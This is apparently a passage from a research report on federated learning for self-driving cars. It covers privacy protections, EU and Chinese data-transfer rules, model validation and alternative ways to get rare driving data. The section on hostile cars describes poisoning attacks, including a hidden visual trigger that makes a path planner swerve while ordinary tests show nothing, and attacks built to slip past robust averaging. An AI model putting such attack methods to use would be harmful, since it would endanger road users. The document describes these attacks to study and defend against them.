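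| Car | True value | Random numbers | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.75 | + 3.1 + 7.4 | 11.25 |
| Motorway | 0.45 | − 3.1 + 2.6 | −0.05 |
| Snow | 0.25 | − 7.4 − 2.6 | −9.75 |

The values sent add up to 1.45, the same average as before, because each random number is added once and subtracted once. Practical systems do this for every parameter, with far larger random numbers. They also need a way to remove the random numbers left in the total when a car loses its connection halfway, which will happen often in a fleet.

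Secure aggregation hides each car's update from the server, but the sum can still reveal a rare event. In the example of one car in 10,000 that met an overturned lorry, the average moved by 0.0001. The server can multiply that by 10,000 and find that the updates add up to 1, a total that a single car could have produced by learning the shape completely, though the server can't tell which one. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that hiding updates from the server does not limit what the released model reveals.

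*Images in Motion?* (2025), a study of leakage from video, notes that an attacker who knows which clients took part in which rounds might be able to separate their updates. If two rounds include the same cars except for one, much of the difference between their summed updates may come from that car. Hiding individual updates also stops the server from checking them for tampering.

### Differential privacy

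Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a participant from the model, whatever else they know. Training includes some randomness, so the same data can lead to different models. Take any set of possible models, and let *p* be the probability that training produces one of them when a given participant's data is included, and *p′* the probability when it is left out. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

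$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} p' + \delta$$

for every such set and every participant, and also with *p* and *p′* exchanged. A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without that participant, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker's test wrongly accuses 5% of the cars that did not take part. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the test can catch at most 13.6% of those that did, since *e* is about 2.72. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the formula offers no useful protection against this test.

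What counts as a participant matters as much as ε. If the rule protects each clip, it hides whether any one clip was in the training data. But a commuter's car may contribute 200 clips of the same route, and the pattern across them stays visible. Protecting the whole car hides that pattern too, but reduces accuracy more.

In federated learning, the usual method has two steps. The car shortens its update $u_k$ if its length exceeds a limit *C*, which is called clipping. The server, or the cars together, then add random noise in proportion to *C*, so that the new model after a round with *m* cars is

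$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is bell-curve noise added separately to every parameter and σ sets its strength.

Secure aggregation greatly reduces the amount of noise needed. If 10,000 cars each added enough noise to protect themselves from the server, the combined noise would be 100 times as large as necessary. If the server sees only the sum, each car can add a hundredth as much noise, and the combined noise is still enough to protect every car.

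### The limit on one car's influence

Differential privacy conflicts with learning from rare events. In the lorry example, with 10,000 cars in every round, *C* = 1 and σ = 1, the car that met the lorry moves the average by 0.0001 per round, and the typical noise is also 0.0001. Over 100 rounds the car's contributions add up to about 0.01, while the noise partly cancels out and reaches only 0.001, so the model has begun to learn about the lorry. But because the car's contribution is ten times the noise, an attacker who compares the models from successive rounds can be almost certain that the car took part.

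To hide the car over 100 rounds, the operator has to raise the noise level σ to about 10. The parameter then ends at roughly 0.01 ± 0.01, so the attacker has little evidence of the car's presence, but the model has also learned almost nothing. The ratio of the car's contribution to the noise determines both how well an attacker can detect the car and how well the model can learn from it.

Giving the car more weight doesn't help. If the server weights it 100 times as heavily, the limit *C* has to be 100 times as high, and the noise grows by the same factor.

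More cars help. If 100 cars in a fleet of a million have met such a lorry, each car's contribution can be as small as the noise while their combined contribution is 100 times as large, provided the lorries look alike enough to push the model in the same direction. Differential privacy therefore prevents learning from an event that only one car has met, but it still allows learning from an event that is rare for each car if enough cars in a large fleet have met it.

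The example understates the effect of the noise because its model has only one parameter. In a real model, the update is spread over millions of parameters, and each receives as much noise as the single parameter did. With 100 million parameters, the noise vector is 10,000 times as long as with one. Training only 1% as many parameters, as low-rank adaptation can, reduces that factor to 1,000.

### Measured losses on rare groups

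Clipping can also weaken the most important updates. If the model already handles ordinary traffic well, ordinary cars send only small updates, perhaps of length 0.5, while the car with the lorry may send one of length 5. With *C* = 1, clipping leaves the small updates unchanged and shrinks the important one to a fifth of its length.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that private training reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned than on lighter-skinned faces, and more on rarely photographed species than on common ones. In a federated language model, accuracy fell most for people with larger vocabularies.

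*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes a model trained on handwritten digits with few examples of the 8. Private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on the well-represented digits and by 68 points on the 8. Group size doesn't fully explain such gaps, since in another of the paper's tests men lost more accuracy than women, even though the ordinary model was less accurate for women. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the gaps to clipping, imbalance in the data, and differences in how strongly a group's distinguishing features show up.

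Collecting more rare data may not make up for the accuracy lost to differential privacy. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) derives error limits that are worse for unusual examples than for common ones, and finds that adding more unusual data no longer improves accuracy under private training. Training without differential privacy, Zheng and colleagues cut the error on one difficult lane change by a third when they added examples of it. A carmaker that used differential privacy couldn't count on the same gain.

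The loss is also larger in federated than in central training, according to *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025), because each client has little data and the noise has a larger effect. On one set of small photographs, accuracy dropped markedly even with ε between 10 and 30, which is very weak protection. The paper's method lets clients choose their own privacy levels and samples those with less strict levels more often. It scored 2.2% higher on average than applying the strictest level to everyone, and 5.7% higher when clients had different kinds of data. Car owners could also choose their own levels, but an owner who accepts weak protection for a recording of a lorry may have little reason not to upload it.

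None of these experiments involved driving, and the size of the loss for a driving model is still unknown. A safety team would need to measure it separately for rare cases, such as cyclists at night and wheelchair users, because the overall average would hardly change.

### Model updates under EU law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to information about an identifiable person. Recordings in the car clearly qualify if they show faces or routes. If the model parameters also qualify, the GDPR applies to the server's handling of them and to their transfer between companies.

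The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection agency addressed the question in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a technical paper rather than a formal position. They conclude that the company in charge has to check case by case whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the devices exchange. They expect reconstructing the data to be difficult, and perhaps impossible in most cases, but they warn companies not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises assessing what an attacker could learn from a single client's update and adding other protections if the risk is real.

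This uncertainty can discourage organisations from using federated learning. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used it to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that the other participant could extract, and the providers did not extend the project. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to the technique, provided that organisations assess the risks.

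Federated learning makes some duties easier to meet but doesn't change others. The table combines the two regulators' points with those in *AI and federated learning*, a guide for drug developers by the law firm Hogan Lovells, applied here to cars.

| Duty | What federated learning changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Use no more data than necessary | The maker receives parameters instead of recordings | The car still records and processes faces and routes |
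| Have a legal basis, such as consent | Little | The maker needs one for training inside the car |
| Inform people | Little | Owners should learn about the training and the risk of leaks, and pedestrians are hard to reach |
| Keep data secure | No central archive for a thief to copy | The maker must protect every car, the connection and the server |
| Stop when consent ends, and delete | The car can leave the training and erase its recordings | The shared model keeps what it learned |

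Deletion is the hardest of these. A maker that holds uploaded clips can remove one and leave it out of the next training run. In federated learning, a car's updates are averaged into the model over many rounds, and with secure aggregation the server never receives the car's individual updates, so it can't subtract them. Retraining without that car would remove its influence, but every other car would have to repeat its part, and many would have erased their recordings. Differential privacy is a partial answer because it limits how much any one car can influence the model. Whether that would satisfy a request for erasure is an open legal question.

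### Sending parameters out of China

China's rules matter to any carmaker that wants one model for the world. DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) describes the guidelines on exporting vehicle data that eight government departments published on 3 February 2026. Storing the data in China isn't enough to avoid them. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, giving someone abroad access to data on a Chinese server also counts as an export. The procedure depends on what a company has sent since 1 January of the current year:

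| Data sent abroad | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three below |
| Ordinary data of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary data of 1 million people or more, or sensitive data of 10,000 or more | Government security assessment |
| Any "important data" | Government security assessment |

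"Important data" is a legal category for data that bears on national security or the public interest. *行稳致远* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun, lists the thresholds for vehicle data. They include data collected by 100,000 or more vehicles in China, more than 2,000 hours of original footage, more than 10 million images, and pictures in which the shorter side of a face is at least 32 pixels or that of a number plate at least 16. A fleet of 100,000 cars records 2,000 hours of footage in just over a minute of driving.

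Federated learning keeps this footage in China, but separate rules cover the parameters. *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), a draft from China's Ministry of Transport, defined the "algorithm parameters" of driving systems as the model's training parameters and weights, which are what federated learning exchanges. The final guidelines also cover algorithm parameters. According to 段 and colleagues, these count as important data if, for example, they come from certain state-funded projects or might affect national technological security or the industry's competitiveness. No list or number defines that last condition, so a company has to argue its own case. The guidelines exempt algorithms that are installed in a car and can't be extracted, which lets carmakers export cars but probably doesn't help one that sends updates to a server abroad.

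Sending image features instead of parameters could be riskier. 段 and colleagues note that the 2,000-hour rule also covers material generated from the footage, which typically includes feature data. A system like FLAD, whose cars send extracted features to a server, would probably cross that threshold quickly if the server were outside China.

For companies registered in Beijing's free trade zone, the Beijing Municipal Government's list raises the threshold for a security assessment of data exported for model training from the sensitive data of 10,000 people to that of 50,000. But the list also includes algorithm parameters, training data and feature data as possible important data, so the operator of a platform like NVIDIA's, which passes whole models between countries, would still need to check whether those models count as important data before adding a Chinese client.

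If updates count as personal data, the exporter also has to inform the people affected, obtain their separate consent and assess the impact, as the draft from China's Ministry of Transport specifies. This is feasible for car owners but nearly impossible for pedestrians. The final guidelines also require systems that send vehicle data abroad to keep a full copy of the network traffic for a week and let inspectors read its content. This is hard to reconcile with secure aggregation, because masked updates look like random numbers. The exporter would probably have to keep the unmasked updates as well, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

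## Can a model be checked and protected when nobody sees its training data?

A carmaker can test how a federated model drives without seeing the recordings that trained it, though testing is weakest against faults that someone has hidden on purpose. The carmaker can't search those recordings for tampering or mistakes, and the usual protections against bad updates also remove unusual good ones. The new international rules on automated driving focus on how safely the finished system behaves, so a carmaker could probably satisfy most of them without seeing the training data.

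### Hostile and faulty cars

Whoever controls a car's software can corrupt what the car contributes to training. They can change its recordings or labels and let training run as usual (data poisoning), or change the parameters before the car sends them (model poisoning). *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) calls clients "Byzantine" if they behave wrongly for any reason. The server often can't tell malice from a fault.

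*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) measured how mislabelling affects models that classify the road surface from camera images so that a car can slow down before it reaches water or gravel. The simulation had 100 cars, 30 of them hostile, and the server picked 20 at random in each of 60 rounds. The hostile cars labelled one dangerous surface as a safer one.

| True surface | False label | Recognised correctly, without and with attack | Mistaken for the false label, without and with attack |
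|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Dry | 72.3%, 44.9% | 5.8%, 30.9% |
| Gravel | Asphalt | 82.2%, 35.5% | 3.1%, 44.1% |
| Severely uneven | Smooth | 67.9%, 46.7% | 9.9%, 50.3% |

The models made the dangerous mistake five to 14 times as often as before.

Hostile cars can also plant a hidden trigger, a particular pattern that makes the model respond wrongly only when it appears. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on a model that plans a path from one image. They used Zenseact's open dataset and 40 simulated cars, four of them hostile, with ten taking part in each round. The hostile cars taught the model to turn right when it saw a certain coloured shape. The researchers then tried the model on a street photograph from Singapore in which a person held up the shape on a computer screen, and it planned a path to the right,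 the opposite of the correct direction.

On ordinary images the poisoned model's average error was 3.19, compared with 3.11 when no car was hostile. A tester would see nothing wrong.

These shares of hostile cars are high. Ten per cent of a million-car fleet is 100,000 cars, which would be hard to break into one by one. But cars of one make run the same software, so a single security flaw could expose all of them, and a faulty update from the maker could corrupt the labels in a whole model year. When three companies train together, one bad participant is a third of the total.

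The research may also be a poor guide to real fleets. Shahsavari, Nourmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, audited more than 60 publications on federated systems that detect hacking in vehicles. They found weak testing against attackers and artificially uniform splits of data among clients.

### Robust averaging

With a plain average, one car can move the result by any amount, and robust averaging limits this. Suppose seven cars train the following-distance model, which is currently set to 1.9 seconds. Five return ordinary values of 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. A car that has been driving on snow returns a genuine 4.0, and a car controlled by an attacker returns −10.

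| Method | What the server does | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all seven | 0.5 s |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.9 s |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, averages the rest | 1.9 s |
| Clipping | Limits each car's change to 0.5 s either way, then averages | 1.9 s |

All three robust methods prevent the tailgating that the plain average would cause. They also remove the lesson about snow, which is reflected in the six honest cars' average of 2.25. Some of that loss would remain even without the hostile seventh car, since the median and the trimmed mean would both be 1.95 and clipping would give 1.98.

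Garg and colleagues measured how much these defenses raised their path planner's error when no cars were hostile. The trimmed mean raised it by about 1%, while Krum, a stricter method that keeps only the update closest to the others, raised it by 14%. They had split the images among the cars at random, so the honest cars had similar data. Real cars' data differ more, and Liu and Papadimitratos point out that honest updates can then vary so much that hostile ones don't stand out.

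Aggregation rules that guard against malicious updates can completely discard what a car learns from a rare event. In the example of an overturned lorry that one car in 10,000 has met, plain averaging gives that car one ten-thousandth of the influence. The median and a trimmed mean that drops 1% of the values at each end both give it none, and the trimmed mean would ignore the event until more than 1% of the cars had learned about it. A server can't give rare updates extra weight and also treat them as suspicious, unless it has some other way to tell an update about a lorry from an attack.

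Robust averaging also fails if too many of the chosen cars are hostile. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a proposed security design for vehicle fleets, acknowledges this limit and proposes monitoring fleet-wide accuracy for signs that attackers have passed it. Garg and colleagues' trimmed mean dropped the two highest and two lowest of ten updates, so it could handle two hostile cars. With four hostile cars among 40, a randomly chosen group of ten includes one on average. About 4% of rounds include three or more, and the chance of at least one such round in 30 is about 72%. That may be how one of their cruder attacks more than doubled the error. Another attack, designed to resemble honest updates, multiplied the error about a million times despite the trimmed mean.

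The best protection came from having the server test updates on its own labelled recordings and reject those that made the model worse. A combination of two such tests held the error between 2.99 and 3.09 under every attack meant to make the model worse overall, although the researchers had supplied the number of hostile cars to expect. It didn't stop the hidden trigger, because the trigger doesn't change how the model performs on ordinary recordings.

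### Inspecting updates that the server can't see

Most of these methods need each car's update, but secure aggregation gives the server only the sum. In the seven-car example, the server would receive only the total, 3.5. Such a low total might suggest that something was wrong, but the server couldn't take a median or identify the car responsible. Each car could clip its own update before hiding it, but a car controlled by an attacker would skip this step. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden update is within the limit, but they require more computing in the car.

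Garg and colleagues cite a compromise called FedGT, which tests overlapping groups of clients to find hostile ones. For example, the server could arrange 100 cars in a ten-by-ten grid and learn only the total of the updates in each row and column. If one row and one column look wrong, the car where they cross is the suspect. This gives weaker privacy, because each car's update is hidden among ten instead of 100.

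The conflict is greater when the server has to repair the model. The defence in *FedTrident* rates each car by its past behaviour, expels those with poor ratings, and subtracts their earlier contributions from the model. This restored performance to about the level without an attack. To subtract those contributions, the server has to keep a separate running total of updates for each car, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

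### Honest mistakes

Most bad training data will probably come from cars that nobody has attacked. Of the 100,000 images in Zenseact's dataset, Garg and colleagues could use only about 80,000 after removing those with missing, incomplete or wrong data, and engineers had curated that collection carefully. A car could run the same checks by itself. Other errors are harder to catch automatically:

- A camera that has shifted by one degree, perhaps after a windscreen replacement, places a cyclist 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres too far to one side. Random shifts partly cancel out across a fleet, but the same fault in every car from one production line does not.
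- If every car makes its pseudo-labels with the same model, every car makes the same mistakes.
- Drivers roll through stop signs, follow too closely and exceed the speed limit. Imitation learning treats all of this as correct driving.

Robust averaging doesn't help when most drivers share a bad habit, because it relies on the majority being right. If five drivers in seven roll through a stop sign at 8 km/h, the median is 8 km/h, and the method discards the drivers who stopped. Waymo avoided the problem in its planning study by using recordings of its own safety drivers.

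A maker can program the car to reject clips in which the driver was speeding or crossed a stop line without stopping. But the maker has to think of each bad habit beforehand, and engineers usually discover such habits by looking at recordings.

### What the rules ask about training data

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations apply from SAE level 3 upwards and require the maker to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The maker does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that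 rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

UN Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Guidance on interpreting it is due for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Driver assistance is covered separately by UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024.

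The UN forum hasn't decided what to ask about training data. Its working group on AI is drafting a reference document that covers risks in training and data management, due by June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October the Netherlands proposed that makers run an audited management system for AI, covering data from collection onwards, so that authorities wouldn't have to repeat the approval for every model update.

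ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers data in more detail. It treats a dataset as having its own life cycle, in which developers specify, verify and maintain it, and it considers properties such as completeness and representativeness. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. That duty doesn't apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval, but the Commission has to take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The main existing EU rule for driverless cars, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), is older than the AI Act, although the Commission has amended it since.

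China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### Meeting the rules without the recordings

A maker could easily record which software version collected the data, which model produced the labels, and which clips the cars rejected and why. Cars can also use secure aggregation to report counts, such as hours driven in snow, so the maker can show what conditions the training covered.

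Label accuracy is harder to demonstrate. The maker could ask consenting owners for a sample of clips and have people check the labels. If 300 clips chosen at random have no labeling errors, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all clips are mislabeled, by the same reasoning as Kalra and Paddock's formula. But owners who agree to share are not a random sample, and 300 ordinary clips might include no rare events. After a crash, investigators also couldn't search the training data for the examples that led to the model's mistake.

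According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN document, regulated safety systems don't learn continuously on the road. A retrained model is a new version, which the maker has to validate again and distribute as a controlled software update. Federated learning fits this expectation quite well, because a maker can run as many training rounds as it likes and treat the result only as a candidate for release.

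Personalised models are harder to validate. A maker could validate one model per region, but could hardly validate a million models that differ only in their batch normalisation statistics.

### Testing before release

If engineers can't check the data, they have to rely more on checking the model. They can start with recordings held centrally and kept out of training, and compare the candidate with the current version separately for night, snow, cyclists and every other category that matters. This only covers situations in the maker's archive. If a fleet has trained the model on overturned lorries and the maker has no recording of one, the maker can't tell whether the model still recognises them after averaging. Cars could test the candidate on their own recordings and report only the scores, but their labels may be wrong.

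The next step is closed-loop simulation. Waymo drives tens of billions of miles in simulation and runs each retrained model through it. Experts then weigh the results alongside the measurements in a safety review.

After that, the maker can install the candidate in customers' cars, where it plans a path but controls nothing, much like Tesla's shadow mode. The car counts how often the candidate disagrees with the driver or the current software, and reports the counts instead of the recordings. A million cars driving 1,000 miles each would cover a billion miles in a month, so an error that occurs once in 10 million miles would show up about 100 times. Because this is open-loop evaluation, it can't reveal errors that build up once the model is steering. The car also needs enough computing power to run both models.

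None of these tests is likely to find a hidden trigger, because the pattern doesn't appear until the attacker shows it. Garg and colleagues found that under one defence the poisoned model scored 2.92 on ordinary images, where lower is better, compared with 3.06 under the same defence with no attacker. A separate check in the car, like Waymo's onboard safety layer, offers some protection if the maker trains it without the fleet's updates. It should reject a path into a ditch, whatever caused it, but might allow a sudden turn into an ordinary side street.

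## What else relieves the shortage, and how does it compare?

Developers have several other ways to get rare driving data, and most of them handle crashes and near-crashes better than federated learning does. Developers can collect clips of unusual moments from cars, simulate dangerous situations on demand, and use large models to add knowledge from web images and text. But these methods do little for a developer who needs recordings that another company can't or won't share.

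### Uploading selected clips

In event-triggered upload, a car sends a clip when certain events occur, such as hard braking or a driver taking over. The maker labels the clips, adds them to a central training set, retrains the model and installs the new version in the cars. The best evidence that choosing data helps comes from a study by Zheng and colleagues, in which extra recordings of one difficult lane change cut the error on that lane change by a third, though only in an open-loop test.

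The maker can also set a trigger to collect clips of one kind of event. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 overturned lorries a month, and the maker has trained a crude detector on a few photographs. If the detector catches 5% of the lorries, the maker receives 50 clips of them, along with many false alarms. After staff sort and label the clips, a retrained detector might catch 30%, so the maker would receive 300 the next month. Federated learning can't easily improve the detector this way, because the clips stay on the cars and nobody sees which ones really show overturned lorries.

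Tesla has the best-known system of this kind. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) puts total deliveries at 9.7 million cars, and 苏 reported in October that they had passed 10 million. Active FSD subscriptions rose from 1.48 million in June to 1.74 million in September. This count includes customers who paid for FSD once, up front (Lambert, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, 2026).

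In October 2025, according to Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI said that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which software picks the most valuable samples. That is about 4.4 million hours a day, ten times as much as Waymo used in its whole planning study. Tesla had delivered about 8.5 million cars by then, which works out to half an hour per car per day, so the figure seems to cover all the driving that Tesla's cars do, not what they upload.

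If each car with an FSD subscription sent just one 30-second clip a week, Tesla would receive 14,500 hours of driving a week, more than NVIDIA used in its largest scaling experiment. At 150 MB a clip, this would take up about 260 TB. Tesla trains at two computing sites in Texas with a combined capacity of more than 205 megawatts. It also uses knowledge distillation to reproduce the driving behaviour of its newer cars' software on older cars' weaker computers.

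Waymo's data loop starts with its own driverless cars. Waymo uses findings from its Critic model and reports from riders and local residents. Automatic labellers categorise the data, engineers retrain the models, and the new version has to pass simulation and a safety review. Because Waymo owns its cars, it doesn't need customers' permission to keep recordings or their Wi-Fi to send them.

Fleet size alone has not produced a driverless car. Tesla's customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD by May 2026, according to Carscoops. Electrek noted that Elon Musk had earlier indicated that 6 billion would be enough. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would have come up about 1,000 times in Tesla's 10 billion miles and about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. But Waymo carries passengers without a driver in 14 cities, while Tesla's customers still have to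 supervise. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to begin unsupervised driving in customers' cars by adding them to its small robotaxi fleet, which operates only in limited areas.

Waymo and Tesla differ in more than mileage. Waymo considers the combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable and finds detailed maps very helpful. The comparison therefore can't show how much additional mileage helps, but it suggests that Tesla lacks something other than miles.

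Tesla's crash figures don't show clearly how much its data has helped. The company reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Critics quoted by Electrek object that Tesla counts crashes differently from the government data in the comparison. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, which Electrek puts at about four times the human rate in similar city traffic. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from two to seven times the human rate.

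Event-triggered upload can also miss hazards that the car fails to detect. If the car drives past one normally, it uploads nothing unless the maker has set a trigger for that hazard. The owner also has to trust the maker with whatever the clips show.

### Waymo's case for driverless miles

Waymo objects to improving driver assistance step by step. It also argues that no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test driver can replace driverless experience, and that a human or a simulator may remove difficulties the system would otherwise have to face.

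Some situations arise only when nobody is driving, so driverless miles provide data that other miles can't. But Waymo's first driverless cars must have learned from other data, so driverless miles can't be necessary for starting a service. They may still be necessary to reach the level of safety Waymo now claims. Waymo gives no experiment that compares models trained with and without driverless data.

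The argument also suits Waymo's business. Waymo has more driverless miles than any other American company, so if nothing replaces those miles, competitors can only catch up slowly. Tesla's emphasis on supervised miles also suits its business, because its customers pay for the software while they collect the miles.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can make a rare event common, provided that engineers correct for this when they calculate the risk. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues did so in 2018 with a technique called importance sampling. Let *x* be one simulated drive, *f*(*x*) the shortest time to a collision during it, and γ the limit below which the drive counts as dangerous. The chance of drive *x* is $p_0(x)$ in ordinary traffic and $p_\theta(x)$ in the altered simulator. After *N* drives, the estimated chance of danger in ordinary traffic is

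$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\;\mathbb{I}\big[f(x_i)\le\gamma\big]$$

where the last symbol equals 1 for a dangerous drive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 1,000, and the tested car crashes in one out of 100 such cases. In 10,000 ordinary drives, a tester would expect 0.1 crashes and probably see none. If the simulator makes cars cut in on half of 10,000 drives, the tester sees about 50 crashes. Each one counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is still about 0.1 crashes in 10,000 ordinary drives, but it is now based on about 50 crashes.

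In the example, the tester already knows what causes crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues had to find out, by running batches of drives and shifting the simulator toward the most dangerous ones. On a simulated multi-lane highway, their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. It also ranked the events by likelihood, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

The estimate depends on the model of ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues trained theirs to imitate drivers in public videos of American highways. If nobody in those videos drove the wrong way, the model would give wrong-way driving almost no probability, and the correction would give wrong-way drives almost no weight in the estimate, however many the simulator produced.

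Newer simulators also reproduce what the cameras would see. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* describes a four-step method:

1. Find the scenes in which the driving model fails.
2. Rebuild them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to camera images.
3. Create harder variations, for example with a more aggressive driver.
4. Train the model on them by reinforcement learning.

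One recording can become hundreds of training exercises this way. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model in two kinds of simulator made from real driving data. One adjusts recorded images to a new viewpoint, and the other is a learned world model that generates the next images based on the car's actions. In both, the driving model's steering errors affect the images it receives next.

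Simulators that reuse recorded images have trouble when the simulated car leaves the recorded route. If the real car passed a van on the left, no camera recorded the van's right side. According to Waymo (2026), such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, while its own generator stays realistic. Waymo is promoting its product, but the missing views are a real problem.

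### Can a generator show what its training data lacked?

Waymo announced its generator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce camera images and matching lidar readings. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, rearranging the road and the traffic, or making the simulated car drive differently. They can also feed in ordinary dashcam footage and get back the scene as a Waymo car would have recorded it. NVIDIA's Cosmos and the British company Wayve's GAIA are similar generators.

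Waymo's generative model relieves the shortage by drawing on video that other people recorded. Waymo says the model can show situations its fleet never observed, and its examples include a tornado, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. This is plausible because the videos used to train Genie 3, on which the model is built, come from far more places than Waymo's cars do. Elephants, for example, are rare on American roads but common in wildlife films.

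The simulator is less reliable for anything those cameras did not record. Waymo's lidar has probably never scanned an elephant on a road, so the simulator has to infer the lidar readings from flat video, and engineers have no real scan to check them against. Behaviour is even harder to simulate, because films show how elephants walk but seldom how one reacts to a car braking in front of it. If the simulated elephant always steps aside, the driving model may learn to drive as though real elephants do too.

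A generator can combine familiar things in new ways, such as snow on a street lined with palm trees, but someone has to request the combination. Even with such a tool, an engineer in 2010 would have had little reason to request a pavement full of electric scooters. Unlike O'Kelly and colleagues' method, the generator also doesn't estimate how often a scene would happen.

Waymo's announcement includes example videos but no measurement of how much the car improves after training on them. The car may still mishandle a situation that Waymo can generate. One video shows a flooded suburban street, and one of Waymo's 2026 recalls covered cars that could slow down for a deeply flooded lane but not stop.

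### Learning by self-play

In self-play, simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. As the model changes, so does the traffic around it, and the cars get into many conflicts that rarely appear in recordings. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, applied this to models that drive from camera images, in three stages:

1. A small model with 2.7 million parameters learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties for things like collisions, comfort and leaving the road. It received exact positions instead of images. Each simulated car weighted the rewards differently, so some drove cautiously and others aggressively. This took 25 billion steps, each one decision by one car.
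2. A larger model learned to drive from simple drawings in which every road user is a box. It controlled all the cars, and the small model showed it what to do in each situation it reached. This is DAgger with many learners at once, and it took 150 million steps.
3. The researchers adapted the part that interprets images to real photographs, using pairs of a photograph and a drawing of the same scene. They left the planning part unchanged.

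This is practical because the drawings are quick to produce. The simulator runs about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, so drawing all 150 million takes less than an hour, though training the model takes much longer. At one image size, the simulator was about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes realistically.

Rowe and colleagues tested their planner in HUGSIM, a simulator where the model drives, and on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that partly imitates closed-loop driving by also starting the car from displaced positions. One version proposes a single path, and the other proposes 64 and picks the one it rates best. Higher scores are better.

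| Planner and training | HUGSIM, average | HUGSIM, hardest scenes | NAVSIM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, imitation | 20.7 | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| One path, self-play | 33.2 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| 64 paths, imitation | 35.7 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| 64 paths, imitation plus simulated recoveries | 38.1 | 25.8 | 54.7 |
| 64 paths, self-play | 38.5 | 21.6 | 50.1 |

Self-play helped the simpler planner most. With the stronger planner, it scored almost the same in HUGSIM as imitation learning that included simulated examples of recovering from mistakes, and lower on NAVSIM-v2. The self-play model scored higher than plain imitation from displaced positions (63.5 against 59.4) and lower from the human driver's actual positions (77.8 against 80.9). One would expect this from a model that has practised recovering but has never copied a human driver.

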